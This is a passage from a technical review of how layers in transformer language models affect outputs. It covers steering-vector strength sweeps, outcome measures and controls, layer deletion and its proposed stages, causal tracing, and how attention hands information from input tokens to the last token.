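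$$\mathrm{Norm}(v)\,W_U$$

which does not depend on the prompt. It does not depend on the layer either, so a sufficiently strong vector should produce the same output wherever a researcher adds it. The shape of a layer profile is therefore partly a product of the chosen strength.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models. The frequency of the target concept mostly followed an S-curve, except where punctuation became the most likely token and the text degenerated. Prediction error rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. The proofs about curve shapes assume perfect training and contexts that contain only one concept. Other experiments have found less regular curves. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that some traits strengthened until the output suddenly collapsed,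 while others only weakened. Tool use got worse at intermediate strengths and settled into a different behaviour at high ones. Neither the vector's length nor the layer's depth predicted which pattern would occur.

Comparing layers' effects over a range of strengths is safer than comparing them at a single strength. Raj tried nine coefficients between −2 and 2 at each candidate layer and compared the layers by their best gains in both directions. Another option is to compare the largest effect each layer gives before damage to ordinary text passes a set limit.

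### Choosing what to measure

The table above also shows how much a profile depends on the outcome measure. The logit difference between "glad" and "table" rises steadily, while the probability of "glad" rises and falls. Near certainty, even a large change in logits barely changes the probability. For example, raising a token's probability from 99% to 99.9999% requires 9.22 more logits but adds less than one percentage point (*Forbidden Facts*, 2023).

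The choice of measure can change where an effect appears to be. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when they measured probability, but only 1.22 when they measured logit difference for the same patches. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several measures, and trust logit difference most when the results disagree. But logit difference covers only two tokens, so it can keep rising while a third token becomes the most likely or the text becomes incoherent.

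Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers the entire vocabulary. For original probabilities $p$ and changed probabilities $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This measure is zero if nothing changes and positive otherwise, so unlike logit difference, it cannot distinguish a positive effect from a negative one, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes. It is more useful for measuring side effects on unrelated prompts.

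To find out whether behaviour changes, researchers have to let the model write and then judge the text. Raj chose steering settings on multiple-choice questions and then had another language model score free responses from 0 to 4. Steering changed the sycophancy score as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. The judging method may also be unreliable. Khan and colleagues detected refusals by keywords, and at the highest strength they used, the results matched an independent judge's only half the time.

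Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, show that the way performance is measured can greatly change which layers seem important. They removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Only the earliest layers seemed important when they compared the likelihoods the models assigned to the possible answers, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in performance when the models had to generate answers freely.

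Song and colleagues conclude that multi-step reasoning and coherence over longer texts need the full depth of the network. That is plausible, but damage to the network is also more likely to show up in free generation than in likelihood scoring. In free generation, one wrong token can throw off everything after it, and a model may compute the right answer but fail to output it in the expected form. Likelihood scoring only requires the model to rank the right option above a few others, and guessing gets some questions right. The results show that the deep layers matter for producing an answer, but not how much of that is due to reasoning.

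### Controls for a sweep

The basic control is a random direction of the same length as the steering vector. Raj tested 20 such directions for each of 109 steering settings. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, and the random directions raised it by about 0.001. Because sensitivity varies with depth, a sweep across layers should include this comparison at every layer.

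However, random directions are a weak test because they are almost orthogonal to anything the model represents. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given vector is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) also point out that vectors of equal length can disturb the output to very different degrees. They adjusted every control vector until it caused the same KL divergence on neutral prompts as the real steering vector. At layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, their vector against sycophancy still beat all 320 random directions.

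They also made 320 control vectors from the same examples by randomly swapping the positive and negative members of each pair. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, but all four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it. Shuffling had left much of the original direction in place, so researchers who use this control should report how similar the shuffled vectors are to the real one.

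A vector for an unrelated concept tests whether any meaningful direction would have the same effect. Wu and colleagues required a Paris vector to raise words about Paris relative to words about Tokyo, a Tokyo vector to do the reverse, and random vectors to do neither. Without the test of the Tokyo vector, a vector that only makes the model talk about cities might be mistaken for a representation of Paris.

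Researchers should check coherence separately from the effect they are measuring. In some of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, common detectors for loops and very short outputs found no degenerate text, even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. Khan and colleagues excluded incoherent outputs before calculating refusal rates, which removed about 24% of the data at layer 20. If the excluded share varies by layer, the effects at different layers are measured on different selections of outputs, so researchers should report that share alongside the effect.

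Testing the chosen layer on held-out prompts guards against picking a layer by luck. If a sweep covers 32 layers, the true effect is zero at all of them, and each estimate has an independent random error of about 0.1, the largest estimate will be about 0.2 on average. Testing on new prompts removes this bias. Raj fixed each layer and strength before the final test, and the average gain barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.124. Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested those settings on others. In five Qwen3 models, 71% to 100% of concepts passed, compared with 25% to 88% at a layer and strength fixed by hand.

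Finally, each layer's estimate needs a measure of uncertainty. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the prompts with replacement and records how much the average effect varies. The researcher should resample whole prompts, because several outputs from one prompt are not independent. For a rate of 87.5%, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a 95% interval of 79 to 93% when they treated every output as independent, and 77 to 97% when they resampled prompts. To compare two layers, the researcher should calculate the difference in effect for each prompt and bootstrap those differences. This removes the variation that comes from some prompts being easier to influence at every layer, so two layers can differ reliably even if their separate intervals overlap.

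## What happens when whole layers are removed

Removing one whole layer at a time is the coarsest way to measure how each layer affects the output. The researcher does not have to choose a vector or its strength, which avoids the scaling problems of steering vectors. But the result shows only that a layer matters, not which information in it matters.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, either deleted a layer or swapped it with the next one in four GPT-2 models and four models from Pythia, a family built for research. The eight models had 12 to 48 layers each. Without retraining, their most likely next token stayed the same 72–95% of the time.

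That range evidently leaves out the first layer. Deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one. The contributions of these layers seem fairly close to independent of one another. If they were fully independent, swapping two layers would do no harm, because the residual stream is a sum and the order of its terms would not matter.

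Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, so without it every later layer receives input unlike any it received in training. They think the model tolerates the removal of middle layers because several routes through the network support the same prediction and because later layers compensate for the loss.

### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues used these profiles and other measurements to propose that models process text in four stages. In the earliest stage, which they call detokenization, the first few layers join tokens into words and names. These layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and some heads gather the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split, such as "shenanigans". One such head is in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B.

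The next stage is feature engineering, in which the model determines what the words mean in context. As evidence, the researchers trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy rose up to the middle layers and then fell. At the same depths, the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions, so the model had apparently not yet turned these features into a next-token prediction.

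The prediction ensembling stage starts at about the model's midpoint. In this stage, the logit-lens predictions approach the model's final prediction, and "prediction neurons" become common. These are MLP neurons whose output strongly raises the logits of a small set of tokens, and they are most common at about 85% of the model's depth. A probe that combined several prediction neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than a probe on any single one.

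In the last layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the logits of a small set of tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening. They tested it by running a block of layers twice, and found that repeating blocks from the second half of the model made the final prediction more certain.

Apart from this test and the deletions, the evidence is correlational. The probes show that information is present, and the neuron counts come from the weights alone. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may progress differently. The stages are a reasonable first guess about what a layer does, but they cannot replace a profile of the behaviour being studied.

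### Effects on the current token and on later ones

The model predicts the next token from the state at a position, and attention carries information from that state to later positions. Deleting a layer at every position disturbs both. Csordás and colleagues separated the two effects in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

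They first ran each prompt normally and recorded what every layer added to the residual stream, $w_l$. They then ran it again without layer $s$, by setting $h'_s = h'_{s-1}$, and let the later layers recompute their contributions $w'_l$. For every later layer $l > s$, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert w_l - w'_l\rVert}{\lVert w_l\rVert}$$

If a layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) when an earlier layer is skipped, the difference has length 3 and the relative change is 3/5, or 0.6. The researchers kept the largest value over all positions and prompts, since a layer might depend on an earlier layer's result only occasionally. They also measured how much the output probabilities changed.

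Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers added, whereas skipping one in the second half changed it little. Yet the late layers mattered just as much for the output probabilities. Each of them therefore helps with the prediction while depending little on the others. (The paper's abstract says that skipping late layers has a much smaller effect on predictions, which according to the main text is true only of later tokens.)

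Csordás and colleagues isolated a layer's effect on later tokens by skipping it only up to a chosen position in the text and measuring changes only after that position. In this test, layers in the second half of the model had hardly any effect, except for a few near the top, and they influenced later predictions much less than layers in the first half did.

The architecture explains some of this. Skipping the last layer at earlier tokens cannot affect later ones, because no attention block follows it. But layer 45 still has 35 layers above it, so the architecture does not explain a sharp drop near the middle. More seriously, the layers' contributions also shrink relative to the residual stream at about that depth. Skipping a late layer is then a smaller change, so a small effect could mean either that later layers ignore what that layer adds or that it adds little. Taking the maximum makes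 the low values more convincing, but a computation that the model rarely performs might not occur in ten maths problems.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) removed much more at once from four 32-layer models. In one version, they froze the earlier tokens' states after a chosen layer, so every higher layer attended to the same states. This amounts to skipping all the higher layers at those positions. With the top half frozen, the models did about as well as usual on 194 questions about capital cities. In another version, they replaced the earlier tokens' states with random vectors of the same length. This left performance largely intact only in about the top 30% of layers.

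The two results differ because, between roughly 50% and 70% of the depth, the current token still needs information from earlier tokens, but those tokens' states need no further processing. Beyond roughly 70%, the current token hardly needs that information for these questions.

Results on the other tasks were less consistent. When Mistral-7B had to find answers in a paragraph, freezing was harmless only from layer 30 upwards. The maths model Llemma-7B could still add single-digit numbers with the top half of its layers frozen, but random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of layers. Removing the attention blocks from any tested layer upwards reduced its accuracy to chance.

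### Do harder problems use more layers?

A model that solves a problem in steps within a single pass has to compute each step in a later layer than the step it depends on. Harder problems should then make more use of late layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect at later tokens of skipping layer $l$ at earlier ones. In a model with four layers, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from first layer to last give a score of 2, and the reverse order gives 3. The researchers used competition maths problems with graded difficulty and questions that chain together a known number of facts, with 20 examples per level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. However, it only measures effects on later tokens, so a model could do more computation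 in late layers to predict its next token without raising the score.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, asked the same question about "effective depth", the point at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. They tried three definitions. The first is the layer where contributions switch, on average, from pointing against the residual stream to pointing along it. The other two use the logit lens. The second is the layer where the KL divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the third is the layer where the overlap between the top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B as fractions of its 64 layers. HellaSwag tests how well a model completes everyday descriptions, and AIME24 is a set of hard competition problems.

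| Definition | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of contributions | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| KL divergence | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Top-five overlap | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

More than a quarter of the layers lie beyond the effective depth under the first definition, but at most 6% do under the last. A claim that a model "wastes" some share of its layers therefore means little without the definition.

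Hu and colleagues conclude that the fraction stays roughly the same across model sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, across tasks, and in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. Their numbers vary a little more across tasks than this conclusion suggests. By the first definition, seven of the twelve models had a greater effective depth on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, and only two had a smaller one. From GSM8K to the much harder AIME24, effective depth rose in three models and fell in four. Models may use somewhat more layers for maths than for everyday text, but they do not seem to use more for harder maths than for easy maths. Hu and colleagues call the logit-lens measures unstable. In one small model, the KL definition gave layer 1 on GSM8K and layers 20 and 24 on the other tasks.

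Whether a model uses more layers for harder problems may depend more on its training than on its architecture. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) tested GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on a relational reasoning task. The evidence that depth use grew with difficulty was clearest in models fine-tuned without trying to preserve their general language ability. These models used more layers to combine information on harder problems and reached plausible answers at earlier layers on easier ones. Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on maths problems used more depth for later steps, but fine-tuning a Llama model mostly did not produce this pattern.

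### Layers that mathematics depends on

Removing a single late layer can greatly reduce a model's accuracy at maths, which we wouldn't expect if most layers were interchangeable refinements. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the weights of one layer to zero, which has the same effect as skipping it, and had the model solve maths problems. Accuracy fell by 60–80% when they removed layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, or either layer 15 or layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the largest drops from removing a single layer were only 10–30%, excluding the earliest layers, which the models need to write coherent text.

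The same layers stood out at all five levels of difficulty, and in versions of the models trained with instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning. Qwen still wrote fluent text without layer 23, so the drop in its maths performance was not part of a general breakdown.

Layer 23 is more than 80% of the way through Qwen, in the half that supposedly only refines predictions. The two findings are compatible because late layers affect the token being generated, and a written solution contains many tokens. Suppose removing a layer changes the top prediction 5% of the time, the lowest rate in Lad and colleagues' range. If the changes are independent, a 100-token solution has a $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, chance of staying unchanged. Many changes affect only the wording, but one wrong digit can make the result wrong. A three-token factual answer would stay unchanged 86% of the time.

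The length of maths solutions could explain why removing layers generally hurts maths more than factual recall, but not why layer 23 matters so much more than most other layers, since the solutions are long whichever layer is removed. This suggests that layer 23 performs a specific computation, but removing the layer doesn't show what that computation is.

The gap that Song and colleagues found between ranking answers and writing them can persist after further training. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned models after pruning, which removes layers so that a model takes less compute to run. It found lasting damage to arithmetic and to keeping track of parentheses, even when a model kept most of its performance on classification tests. Removing layers and measuring multiple-choice accuracy is therefore a poor way to find out which layers a model needs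 for reasoning.

### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trace the weakness of deep layers to the pre-norm design. Take a block that adds $f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$ to its input $x$. Its derivative, which describes how a small change in the input affects the output, is

$$I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)}{\partial x}$$

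The identity matrix $I$ passes the change through unaltered, and the other term is the block's response to it. Normalization divides by the typical size of the stream's entries, $\sigma$, so this response shrinks roughly as $1/\sigma$. As the stream grows with depth, the derivative approaches $I$. A small vector added before a late block therefore comes out almost unchanged, and it affects the output mostly directly rather than through the block's response.

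Sun and colleagues also bound how strongly the final state can respond to a change at the first layer:

$$\prod_l \left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_l} + \frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Suppose that $A = 1$, $B = 0$, and $\sigma$ starts at 1 and doubles at every layer. The factors are 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. The first three multiply to 3.75, and infinitely many further layers would raise the product only to about 4.8. The stream in real models grows far more slowly, as the 4.3-fold growth in GPT-2 small shows. If the variance $\sigma^2$ grows only linearly, the bound keeps rising with depth. The proof also assumes independent, normally distributed states and weights, and a derivative near $I$ does not mean that a block adds nothing. It could add a large vector that barely depends on small changes in its input.

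The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Sun and colleagues trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalize, and this changed which layers mattered most. In the pre-norm model, removing most layers after the first barely hurt performance. In the post-norm model, which normalizes after each addition, removing early layers also did little harm, but removing late ones hurt performance badly.

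The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt l$, so layer 25 receives its input at a fifth of the usual size. In the 130-million-parameter model, this reduced the variance after the last layer from about 175 to 25. With the scaling, removing a deep layer did more damage than before, and the damage was more even across layers. The scaling also lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71 in models with a billion parameters.

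Later results cast doubt on the remedy. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, 20 times as many as Sun and colleagues used for their largest comparison. LayerNorm Scaling did not improve prediction error, and it gave a lower depth score than the ordinary design. Sun and colleagues' shorter training doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, because their largest model with LayerNorm Scaling learned slightly more slowly than the ordinary one at first and pulled ahead later. Starting with a shallow model and inserting copies of its middle layers during training did increase the use of late layers. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model's intermediate predictions stopped improving at layer 18, while those of models grown this way improved up to the last layer. *LayerRoPE*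 (2026) reports that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, whereas ordinary pre-norm models kept improving up to 256.

The underlying problem does seem real. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models of equal width with 12 to 32 layers. They replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if the model's loss rose by more than 10%. By this count, 12 of 12 layers were effective in the shallowest model and 18 of 32 in the deepest, so 20 extra layers added six effective ones. (The paper also gives the shallowest model a score of 0.75, which would mean nine effective layers.) The test is strict, because it doesn't count layers whose work is important but linear. The deepest model still performed best, with a perplexity of 13.47 against 13.72.

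New ways of connecting layers alter the effects of skipping a layer more than new normalization does. *DepthBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten designs in models with about 400 million parameters. One of them, hyper-connections, keeps several residual streams and learns how to mix them. Another, attention residuals, gives each layer a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs. The study used Csordás and colleagues' measure of relative change, but left out skips in the first quarter of the network. In 32-layer models, the relative change exceeded 0.45 for about 1% of layer pairs in the pre-norm design, 7% with hyper-connections and 16% with attention residuals. LayerNorm Scaling gave results close to those of the pre-norm design.

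The removal profiles did not show all of these differences. In both the hyper-connection model and the pre-norm model, removing the first layer did great damage and removing most later layers did little, even though the later layers depended on one another much more with hyper-connections. Models with similarly flat removal profiles can therefore differ considerably in how much their layers depend on one another. Recent large models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 use related designs, so profiles from Llama and Qwen models may not apply to them.

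## Where influence moves from the input tokens to the last token

Removing a layer changes every position in the text at once. When researchers instead change the state at a single position, the layers at which the change affects the output depend on the position. Changing the state at a word in the question usually affects the output in early layers but not in late ones, and the pattern is reversed for the last token. A position-by-layer map shows both patterns in a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer, where each cell gives the effect of changing that one state.

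### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues produced the best-known early maps in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), while trying to find where a model recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is the noise-based form of patching that Zhang and Nanda later tested. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" to obscure the subject. They then restored the internal state from the noise-free run at one position and layer at a time, and measured how much of the probability of the right answer, "Seattle", came back.

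Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. They called this region of the map the early site. They also found a late site at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, which they had expected because the model makes its prediction there.

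They then restored the outputs of MLP and attention blocks separately. At the early site, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the last token. They also restored a state at the subject token while holding that token's MLP outputs in later layers at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Evidently, the middle MLP blocks need to process the low-layer states, while the higher-layer states already contain the result.

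"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes from causal tracing that MLP blocks in the middle layers receive a representation of the subject and add remembered facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies those facts to the last token. The paper also edits facts by changing weights in the middle-layer MLP blocks, although the layer with the largest effect in a trace is not necessarily the best one to edit.

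The size of these effects depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise can give much higher peaks than swapping in another word. The MLP results are also blurred across depth, because one block contributes so little that the researchers had to restore several neighbouring layers together.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) repeated the procedure on two newer models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It found the same two sites in both, an early one dominated by MLP blocks and a late one dominated by attention. Qwen also had a smaller contribution from attention in early layers.

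Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "Needle" is the first position with access to the whole name. This can't fully explain the early site's position, because Park and Jo found the same site in two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words and let every position attend to every other. The peaks were weaker and more spread out, but they were still at the subject's last token. One model started from Qwen's weights and may have inherited the pattern, but the other, LLaDA, was trained from scratch.

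### Two phases in calendar arithmetic

Haim and McNamee compared edits to the input with edits to the last token. They used 144 prompts of the form "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from January is", covering every combination of twelve intervals and twelve starting months. They took the month name with the highest logit as the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B was right 95% of the time, Mistral 7B 85% and Qwen2.5 7B 70%.

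Input and output edits both steer the model by adding the difference between two average states, or centroids. An input edit uses the average state at each starting month's own token, such as "January" or "February", and adds the difference at that token. An output edit uses the average last-token state across prompts for which the model predicted the same month, and adds the difference only at the last token. The effect of either edit is the change in the logit difference between the new answer and the original one.

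In all three models, input edits had the larger effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and output edits in the last third. Starting months and answers are both months, so a vector for one might have worked by directly promoting the other. To rule this out, Haim and McNamee also edited the interval, for example from "Two" towards "Three", and these edits too worked only in the early phase.

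They found the same pattern in 49 prompts about days of the week and 144 about hours on a clock, although the models were less accurate on some of these prompts (Mistral answered 59% of the weekday questions correctly). They defined the change point as the layer where the curves for interval edits and output edits are closest. When they located it by finding where the smoothed curves cross, the estimates for the three tasks agreed to within 2.5% of the model's depth, which is less than one layer in a 32-layer model.

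As with patching, the architecture determines both ends of these curves. An input edit before the first layer is equivalent to replacing the month in the prompt with the other one, and after the last layer it cannot affect the prediction. The output vector is zero before the first layer, because every prompt ends in the same word, and after the last layer it changes the prediction directly. The experiment shows where the curves cross and how abruptly. Output edits may also have little effect in early layers partly because their vectors are short, since the last token's states barely differ there between the groups of prompts.

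### Angle and length

Haim and McNamee next tested whether a state's influence depends on its direction or its length. Turning each state to the direction of the target average while keeping its length still changed the answer on the last token in the late phase. Rescaling each state to the target's average length while keeping its direction had no consistent effect at any layer or position. Both results held in all three tasks.

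A related pattern appeared in ordinary text from Wikipedia. For different tokens near the ends of 1,000 passages, states separated by smaller angles tended to give more similar predictions, but only in the late phase. The straight-line distance between states, which also depends on the lengths of the state vectors, had no stable relation to how similar the predictions were.

The null result for length is less surprising than the positive result for direction. The final normalization removes the length of the last state, so rescaling that state after the last layer cannot change the output. Haim and McNamee suggest that length controls how concentrated the probabilities are, but their formula leaves out this normalization. Changing a state's length to match the average for another month may also be a very small change.

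The result for input tokens is harder to explain. Turning the state at "January" to the direction of "February" had almost no effect, even in early layers where adding the vector worked well. But after this change, the embedding of "January" would differ from that of "February" only in length, and the first block's normalization removes that difference, so the model should answer almost as if the prompt contained "February". In later layers, turning a state to an average direction might erase information specific to the prompt, but early states contain little such information. The experiments therefore give stronger support to the claim that direction matters in the late phase than to the claim that it matters only there.

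### How attention hands the information over

Attention explains why editing an input token's representation stops changing the answer at later layers. The attention heads in each layer read the states left by the previous layer, so a change made at position $j$ after layer $l$ can reach the answer only through attention in layers $l+1$ and above. If attention in earlier layers has already copied the relevant information from $j$ to later positions, the change has no effect. The original information can still be present at $j$, because copying does not remove it.

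When Llama 3.1 8B processes "Two months from January is", the state at "January" represents the starting month in the early layers. Attention has not yet copied that information to the last token, "is". If a researcher moves the state at "January" towards "February" in these layers, later attention copies February to the last token instead, and the answer shifts from March towards April.

The model then has to add two months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how it does this for similar questions. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum and then converts 14 to February. A group of 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18 takes part in the addition, whether the question is about months or another cycle. The same method would give 2 + 1 = 3, or March, for two months after January.

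Once the last token represents March, moving "January" towards "February" is too late to change the answer. The researcher can still get April by adding the difference between April and March to the last token's representation. This would not work in the early layers, because attention has not yet brought the interval and the starting month to the last token.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) patched one position at a time in a single prompt, using the model Phi-2. The prompt contains the words "hot dog was", and Phi-2 normally continues it with something about food. The donor prompt has "cold dog" instead of "hot dog". The table shows the results.

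| Patched position | Layer 2 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "hot" | Still about food | Still about food |
| "dog" | "panting heavily" | Still about food |
| "was" | Still about food | "shivering in the cold" |

Patching "hot" had no effect at any layer because attention in the first layer had already copied it to "dog". At layer 4, an MLP block at "dog" detected the compound. At layer 5, a head at "was" placed 91% of its attention on "dog". But patching "was" began to remove the food meaning only at layer 12, so attention must have kept moving that meaning to "was" after layer 5. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations (2026)* reports the same shift of influence from the subject to the last token when sentences about who saw whom were patched in three models.

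Other experiments intervene on attention. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) blocked attention to a name that the model had to repeat. Blocking it in a window of layers in the first half of the model caused few or no errors, which suggests that the copying happens later. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied models doing mental arithmetic. They suppressed input-specific processing in the first layers, let the last token receive information from other tokens in only a few middle layers, and confined the remaining computation to the last token. The models kept high accuracy on a wide variety of problems.

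### A single answer token in 22 models

Influence moves to the last token at different depths in different models. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. For example, the first question might be whether chess is a sport, and the second whether it is a game. Armstrong fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No" and measured how much this choice changed the log-odds of "Yes" as the second answer. The study covered 3,600 pairs of questions and 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

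The two versions of each conversation differ only in the answer token, "Yes" or "No", so any difference in the output must start there. Armstrong subtracted the "No" state from the "Yes" state at that token and added the result to the "No" version at one layer. This gives the answer token its "Yes" state from that layer onwards, but later tokens keep any information they received from "No" in earlier layers.

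At the embedding, the patch reproduced between 99.6% and 101.1% of the effect in every model. This share had to be close to 100% because changing the embedding amounts to changing the word. It fell at deeper layers as the answer reached later positions. In the Qwen models, the share stayed near 100% until 35–65% of the depth and then dropped steeply. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, it started to fall at 15–30% of the depth and declined more gradually.

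As an example of how to read these curves, suppose that later positions get 30% of the effect from the answer token at layer 10 and 70% at layer 20, and that these contributions add up. A patch after layer 9 then has the full effect, a patch after layer 10 has 70% of it, and a patch after layer 20 has none. The share can also exceed 100%, and in one base model it reached 135%. This would happen if the first layers to read the answer pushed the second answer the opposite way, because a later patch leaves that early influence at its "No" value.

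Armstrong used the curve to define a readout band. The band starts at the last tested layer where the share is at least 90% and ends at the first later tested layer where it is at most 10%. It spanned layers 4 to 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layers 15 to 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These limits are approximate because the study tested only 13 layers per model. In the final layers of Llama-3.1-70B, later positions still read about 18% of the effect from the answer token.

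Influence therefore does not always move to the last token in the last third of the layers. Where it moves may depend on the prompt's format as well as the model. In the calendar prompts, only one token follows the starting month, so only that token can attend to it. In Armstrong's conversations, a second question follows the answer, and its tokens can attend to the answer at different layers and pass the information to later tokens.

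Further tests support this account. Armstrong patched the outputs of selected attention heads at all positions after the first answer. In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, ten heads accounted for the entire effect. In the models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for 28–40%, so the reading is spread across more heads there. Ten random heads accounted for at most 10%.

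The other test removed a direction shared by the first answers to different questions. Removing it from the answer token at one middle or late layer left 16–88% of the effect, because some of it had already reached later positions. Removing it at every position throughout the readout band left at most 17%. Someone who tried only the single-layer edit might wrongly conclude that the direction mattered little.

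Influence can also move to positions other than the last token. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged states between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it while both processed the same textbook summaries. From layer 14 onwards, exchanging the states at the summary positions had no effect in either direction, but exchanging the states at later positions still had an effect. A map that covered only the summary would show the influence disappearing at layer 14.

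### From an intermediate result to the answer

Even at the last token, different vectors are effective at different layers. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* used prompts in which a conference runs from January to March and the model has to name the month that is equally far after May. The prompt doesn't state the interval, so the model has to work out that January to March is two months and then add two months to May to get July.

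The researchers let the three months vary independently and edited only the last token. To change the interval from $g$ to $g + \delta$, they added the difference between two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}[h_l \mid \text{interval} = g+\delta] - \mathbb{E}[h_l \mid \text{interval} = g]$$

They built a second vector the same way, from prompts grouped by their correct answer. In the example, July should become August if the interval changes from two months to three, or if the answer itself is moved forward by one month.

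In Llama-3.1-8B, which has layers numbered 0 to 31, the interval vector worked best at layers 15 to 17. The answer vector worked better from layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues found the addition neurons. The order was the same in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and for weekdays, musical notes and, where the models' tokenizers allowed it, hours. The change from one vector to the other was more gradual in the two Gemma models.

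To separate the interval from other information, the researchers split each last-token state into an overall average, parts that depend on one month, parts that depend on a combination of two, and a part that depends on all three. The part that depends on January and March together mainly represents the interval, while the three-month part comes to represent the answer. Removing the January-March part caused the largest drop in accuracy at layers 15 to 17. Removing the three-month part sharply reduced accuracy only after layer 17.

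The researchers also tested whether the answer depends on the earlier representation of the interval. When they removed the interval part at layer 15, the three-month part did not rise sharply at layer 18 as it usually does, and it stayed much weaker afterwards. The interval is therefore an intermediate step in computing the answer.

This handover happens at a single position, because the interval and the answer are both at the last token. The interval vector loses its effect once the model has used the interval to compute the answer, whereas in the simpler calendar prompts, an edit to "January" loses its effect once attention has copied the month to the last token. If the interval vector has no effect at layer 20, that is because the model has already used the interval by then.

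## Null effects: information that is present but not used

Changing a representation can have no effect because the model has already used the information or copied it elsewhere. But a vector can also have no effect before either has happened, even at a layer where a probe can detect the concept almost perfectly.

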